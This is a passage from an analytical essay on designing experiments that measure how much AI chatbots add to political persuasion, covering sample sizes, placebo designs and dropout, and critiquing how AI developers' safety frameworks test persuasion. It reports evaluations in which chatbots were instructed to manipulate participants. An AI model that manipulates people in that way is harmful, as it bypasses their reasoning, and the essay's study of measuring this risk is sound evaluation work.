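Halving the difference to be detected quadruples the sample required. In the invented example, 800 people per arm would be enough to detect the conversation's 7-point effect, but detecting the 2-point uplift would take 9,800 per arm. With 800 per arm, the uplift estimate would have a margin of error of about 5 points, so the study could show convincingly that AI persuades people without settling whether AI adds anything.

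Asking people's opinions both before and after the study makes the estimates more precise. If earlier answers predict a quarter of the variation in later ones, the study needs a quarter fewer people. Broockman and colleagues found that earlier answers predicted roughly that much for a single question in a canvassing experiment on abortion. When they combined several questions into an index, the earlier answers predicted 81% of the variation, which would reduce the required sample from 39,200 people per arm to about 7,400. Commercial data can't replace the first survey. In one earlier experiment, commercial data and official records predicted only 0.5% of the variation in people's choice for president.

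The last row of the table is for an experiment that compares everyone a campaign invites. At the 0.88% response rate of Chen and colleagues' paid Meta ad, a conversation that moves people by 5 points moves everyone invited by an average of 0.0088 × 5 = 0.044 points. Each arm would need about 20 million people, and all five together roughly two in five American adults.

### Randomising people after they agree to talk

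Canvassing researchers face the same problem when most people don't answer the door, and they solve much of it with placebo visits. A chatbot study can do the equivalent by sending everyone the same invitation, which doesn't reveal which arm they will be in. The software assigns people to an arm only when they type a first message. The analysis then includes only people who were willing to talk, so those who ignored the invitation no longer dilute the 5-point effect, and each arm needs only about 1,600 people.

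Finding those 1,600 would take about 180,000 invitations per arm, far fewer than 20 million. The placebo design reduces the number of invitations most when few people respond. According to Broockman and colleagues, the number of people a study must try to contact is proportional to 1/*A*² without a placebo and 1/*A* with one, where *A* is the share who can be reached. At a response rate of 0.88%, the placebo design needs about 1/114 as many invitations. For a canvass that reaches a quarter of its list, they calculate that placebo visits reduce the combined cost of the visits and two rounds of surveys by 88%.

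Nickerson's *Scalable Protocols Offer Efficient Design for Field Experiments* (2005) sets out the case for placebos in experiments on voter contact. The method gives an unbiased answer under three conditions:

- The same kinds of people accept the placebo and the real treatment.
- The placebo doesn't affect the outcome.
- The same kinds of people drop out of both groups.

A chatbot study could easily violate the first condition. If one invitation offers a chat about immigration and another offers a chat about cooking, different people will accept each one, so all the arms need the same invitation.

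The study would then give a good estimate of what a conversation does to someone who is willing to have one. The campaign still needs separate measurements of the following:

- **How many people accept, and at what cost.** This has to come from real invitations, ideally from the campaign itself.
- **What the invitation does to everyone else.** An opening text might persuade or annoy some of the people who never reply.
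- **How well ads work on people who would not chat.** The study compares the ad and the AI only among willing talkers. An ad campaign also reaches the other 99%, who may respond differently, so the ads need their own experiment with a general audience.

Researchers can then multiply the response rate by the effect. If 73 of 8,253 people accept and a study with 1,568 people per arm finds an effect of 5 points, the effect across everyone invited is 0.044 points, with a 95% interval of about 0.01 to 0.08. This estimate is almost as precise as the one from 20 million people per arm, but it requires the extra assumption that the invitation has no effect on people who ignore it.

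### Behaviour, delay and drop-out

The study should record actions as well as opinions, because Hackenburg and colleagues found that the AI instructions that changed attitudes most were not the ones that got the most people to sign petitions. Researchers can check turnout, donations and signatures without a survey, but measuring vote choice without one would require randomising whole areas, as in the Florida experiment on online ads.

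Measuring effects that last requires a much larger study. Suppose a conversation moves people by 5 points at first and keeps 40% of that after a month, roughly as the earlier British conversations did. Detecting the remaining 2 points takes 9,800 people per arm at the follow-up, and many participants won't come back. *Dynamic Persuasion* (Baum, Berinsky and colleagues, 2025) surveyed people three times, about a week apart, and kept 61.2% to the end. At that rate, the study would need to start with about 16,000 people per arm. If only 15% of the effect remained after several months, it would need nearly 70,000 per arm at the follow-up alone.

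Campaigns also repeat their messages, and the effect of repetition is hard to measure. Baum and colleagues wanted to know whether a second partisan news article adds to the effect of the first, but concluded that a proper test would need an unrealistic number of participants. If one ad moves people by 2 points and a second adds 1 more, detecting the difference between one ad and two takes 39,200 people per arm. A study of uplift can avoid this problem by testing a realistic package, such as ten ads over a month, without measuring each ad's contribution.

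Dropout can make a chatbot look persuasive when it isn't. Suppose half of the 1,000 people in one arm support a policy, and the chatbot changes nobody's mind but irritates 50 opponents into quitting. Support among those who remain is 500/950 = 52.6%, an apparent gain of 2.6 points, which is more than the uplift in the invented example. A survey before the treatment lets researchers check whether the people who left one arm held different views from those who left another. Researchers should also report how the result would change if everyone who left had been an opponent.

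### Issues, opponents and ad platforms

Adding participants can't make up for testing too few issues. Suppose AI's lead over ads varies between issues with a standard deviation of 3 points. A study of one issue, even with a million participants, could then easily overstate or understate the average lead across issues by 3 points. Averaging over ten issues reduces the typical error from this source to just under 1 point. The experiment should include some issues where the AI argues for the left, some where it argues for the right, and at least one contest between candidates.

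In most experiments, participants see no reply to the AI, but in a real campaign the opponent responds. The researchers could randomly show half the people in each arm the other side's best ad a few days later. If the AI conversation beats the ads by 2 points without a reply and by half a point with one, most of its advantage depends on the opponent not replying. Some participants could talk to the opponent's chatbot instead of seeing its ad, since both sides can buy the same models.

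The researchers also have to stop the ad platform's delivery algorithm from undoing the randomisation. They can largely do this by randomising people after they agree to talk. Meta's algorithm may still affect who sees the invitation, but everyone who accepts goes to the researchers' own site, where the software assigns them to an arm. For ads on the platform itself, the researchers should randomise a voter list before uploading any of it, then compare everyone assigned to each arm.

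### How AI developers test persuasion

AI companies also run persuasion tests, and their methods vary widely. In 2024 OpenAI classed political persuasion as a medium risk for its o1 model, based mainly on how persuasive raters thought its messages were. Chen and colleagues object that such ratings rarely correlate with how much the messages change opinions, so the test could greatly overstate or understate the risk.

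An invented example shows how ratings can mislead. Suppose 60% of an audience already supports a policy and 40% does not.

| | Supporters' rating out of 100 | Opponents' rating | Average rating | Opponents persuaded | Gain in support |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Message A | 80 | 40 | 64 | 2% | 0.8 points |
| Message B | 60 | 50 | 56 | 10% | 4 points |

Message A gets the higher rating because supporters enjoy it, but they can't be persuaded any further. Message B persuades five times as many people. A company that tested its models by ratings might train or release the wrong one without noticing.

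Anthropic's 2024 test avoided this problem by asking for people's opinions before and after they read an argument. But Chen and colleagues point out that readers of the human-written arguments were much more likely to have already taken part. They also note that Anthropic compared AI and human arguments across all the claims together, not claim by claim. If the AI's arguments had happened to concern easier claims, it would have looked more persuasive than it was.

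Google's tests come closer to measuring uplift. For the *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), researchers recruited 610 people through Prolific. Some talked to a chatbot that was instructed to persuade them and given a set of manipulative techniques it could use. Others read flashcards with common arguments for or against the same position. The researchers recorded changes of opinion and whether people were willing to donate or sign a petition. Gemini 3 Pro and its predecessor both did better than the flashcards on most measures, and the difference between the two models was not statistically significant.

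The study was too small to rule out a substantial difference between the models. Even if each model had talked to 421 people, the number in the entire chatbot condition, the study could reliably have detected only a gap of at least about 10 percentage points on a yes-or-no outcome near 50%. Changes on an opinion scale can be measured more precisely, but finding "no significant difference" on donations or petitions is weak evidence that the models were equally effective. Flashcards are also a weaker comparison than an ad that has outperformed 19 others.

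*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) describes the full method and a much larger set of results, from nine studies with 10,101 people in the United States, Britain and India on public policy, finance and health. The studies compared the chatbot with flashcards that also favoured one side. The researchers gave the model the same hidden goal in two conditions, telling it to use manipulative techniques in one and not to deceive anyone in the other.

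The results differed significantly between topics and between countries, so a test on British opinions about policy is weak evidence about investors in India. King (2026), in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, adds that the AI was least effective on health. The number of manipulative techniques a model used did not consistently predict how much it influenced people, so a developer can't replace the experiment with far cheaper software that counts those techniques in transcripts. Google has published the materials, so outside researchers could run the same study with a campaign ad in place of the flashcards.

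### How safety frameworks treat persuasion

Several AI companies have published frameworks that list the dangerous abilities they test for and the steps they will take if a model has them. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has an exploratory threshold for harmful manipulation. A model reaches it if it can systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, in a way that would reasonably lead to additional harm on a severe scale. A footnote defines "additional" as relative to a world without generative AI.

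That definition requires a comparison with everything a manipulator could do without AI, including professional ads and canvassers. Google's published test uses flashcards, so it can't show how much harm AI would add by that definition. The framework uses another baseline when Google decides whether to release a model. If a competitor's public model has similar abilities and weaker safeguards, Google may count the extra risk from its release as low. This is sensible for a single release, but a series of such decisions could leave the public with much more persuasive models, even if each one added little to the last.

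The word "manipulation" also narrows what these rules cover. Akbulut and colleagues define it as influence that bypasses or weakens a person's ability to reason, unlike persuasion with facts and sound arguments. The European Union's AI Act bans subliminal techniques and the exploitation of people's vulnerabilities only if they cause significant harm or are likely to. A chatbot that swung an election with accurate facts would probably fall outside both definitions. The distinction matters for ethics and law, but a study of uplift should count every changed mind, then separately examine how the AI changed it.

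OpenAI no longer treats persuasion as a danger to measure under its Preparedness Framework. In April 2025, *Updating our Preparedness Framework* moved it to the company's rules for model behavior, limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would look for violations by monitoring how people use its models after release. The risk ratings in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement. One of the models on that card, Terra, moved opinion by about 13 points in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment.

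*OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, a critical essay, rightly objects that persuasion is no longer even a research category, OpenAI's label for possible severe risks that it is still studying. Monitoring can find a real influence campaign, which no laboratory test can do, and give some idea of how many people the campaign reaches. But it can't show whether a new model is twice as persuasive as the last one, and it finds the problem only after release. Google's tests measure persuasion among paid participants, but not how many people a real campaign would reach. Estimating the risk requires both monitoring and testing.

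xAI has kept persuasion on its list. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) includes an assessment of harmful manipulation alongside assessments of weapons and cybersecurity risks.

### A checklist for published effects

Readers can ask the same few questions about any published figure. The table applies them to the finding by Hackenburg and colleagues that AI conversations raised the share of people who signed a real petition by 19.7 percentage points.

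| Question | The petition study |
| --- | --- |
| What did the comparison group get? | A neutral AI chat, so the figure is an effect over no persuasion, not an uplift. |
| Was the rival method in the same experiment? | There was no rival method. Earlier petition experiments had other causes and other participants. |
| Did each group get equal time and money? | Both groups chatted with an AI. The study did not compare costs. |
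| What did the researchers measure? | Completed signatures, which are real actions, though easy ones. |
| When did they measure it? | Straight after the chat. A signature can't fade, but support for the cause can. |
| Could drop-out explain the result? | People who gave up partway through signing counted as not signing, which guards against exaggeration. |
| How many issues were there? | Eight petitions on varied subjects, which is better than most studies. |
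| Would people have taken part unpaid? | Unknown. The researchers say such engagement may be hard to scale outside a paid survey. |

If 0.88% of the people invited held a conversation, as on Meta, the 19.7-point effect would come to about 0.17 points across everyone invited (0.0088 × 19.7), or fewer than two extra signatures per 1,000 invitations. At about $3.67 per conversation, each extra signature would cost roughly $19, assuming the full effect held outside the study. Whether AI adds anything depends on how many signatures an organiser could get for the same $19 from ordinary emails or volunteers with clipboards.
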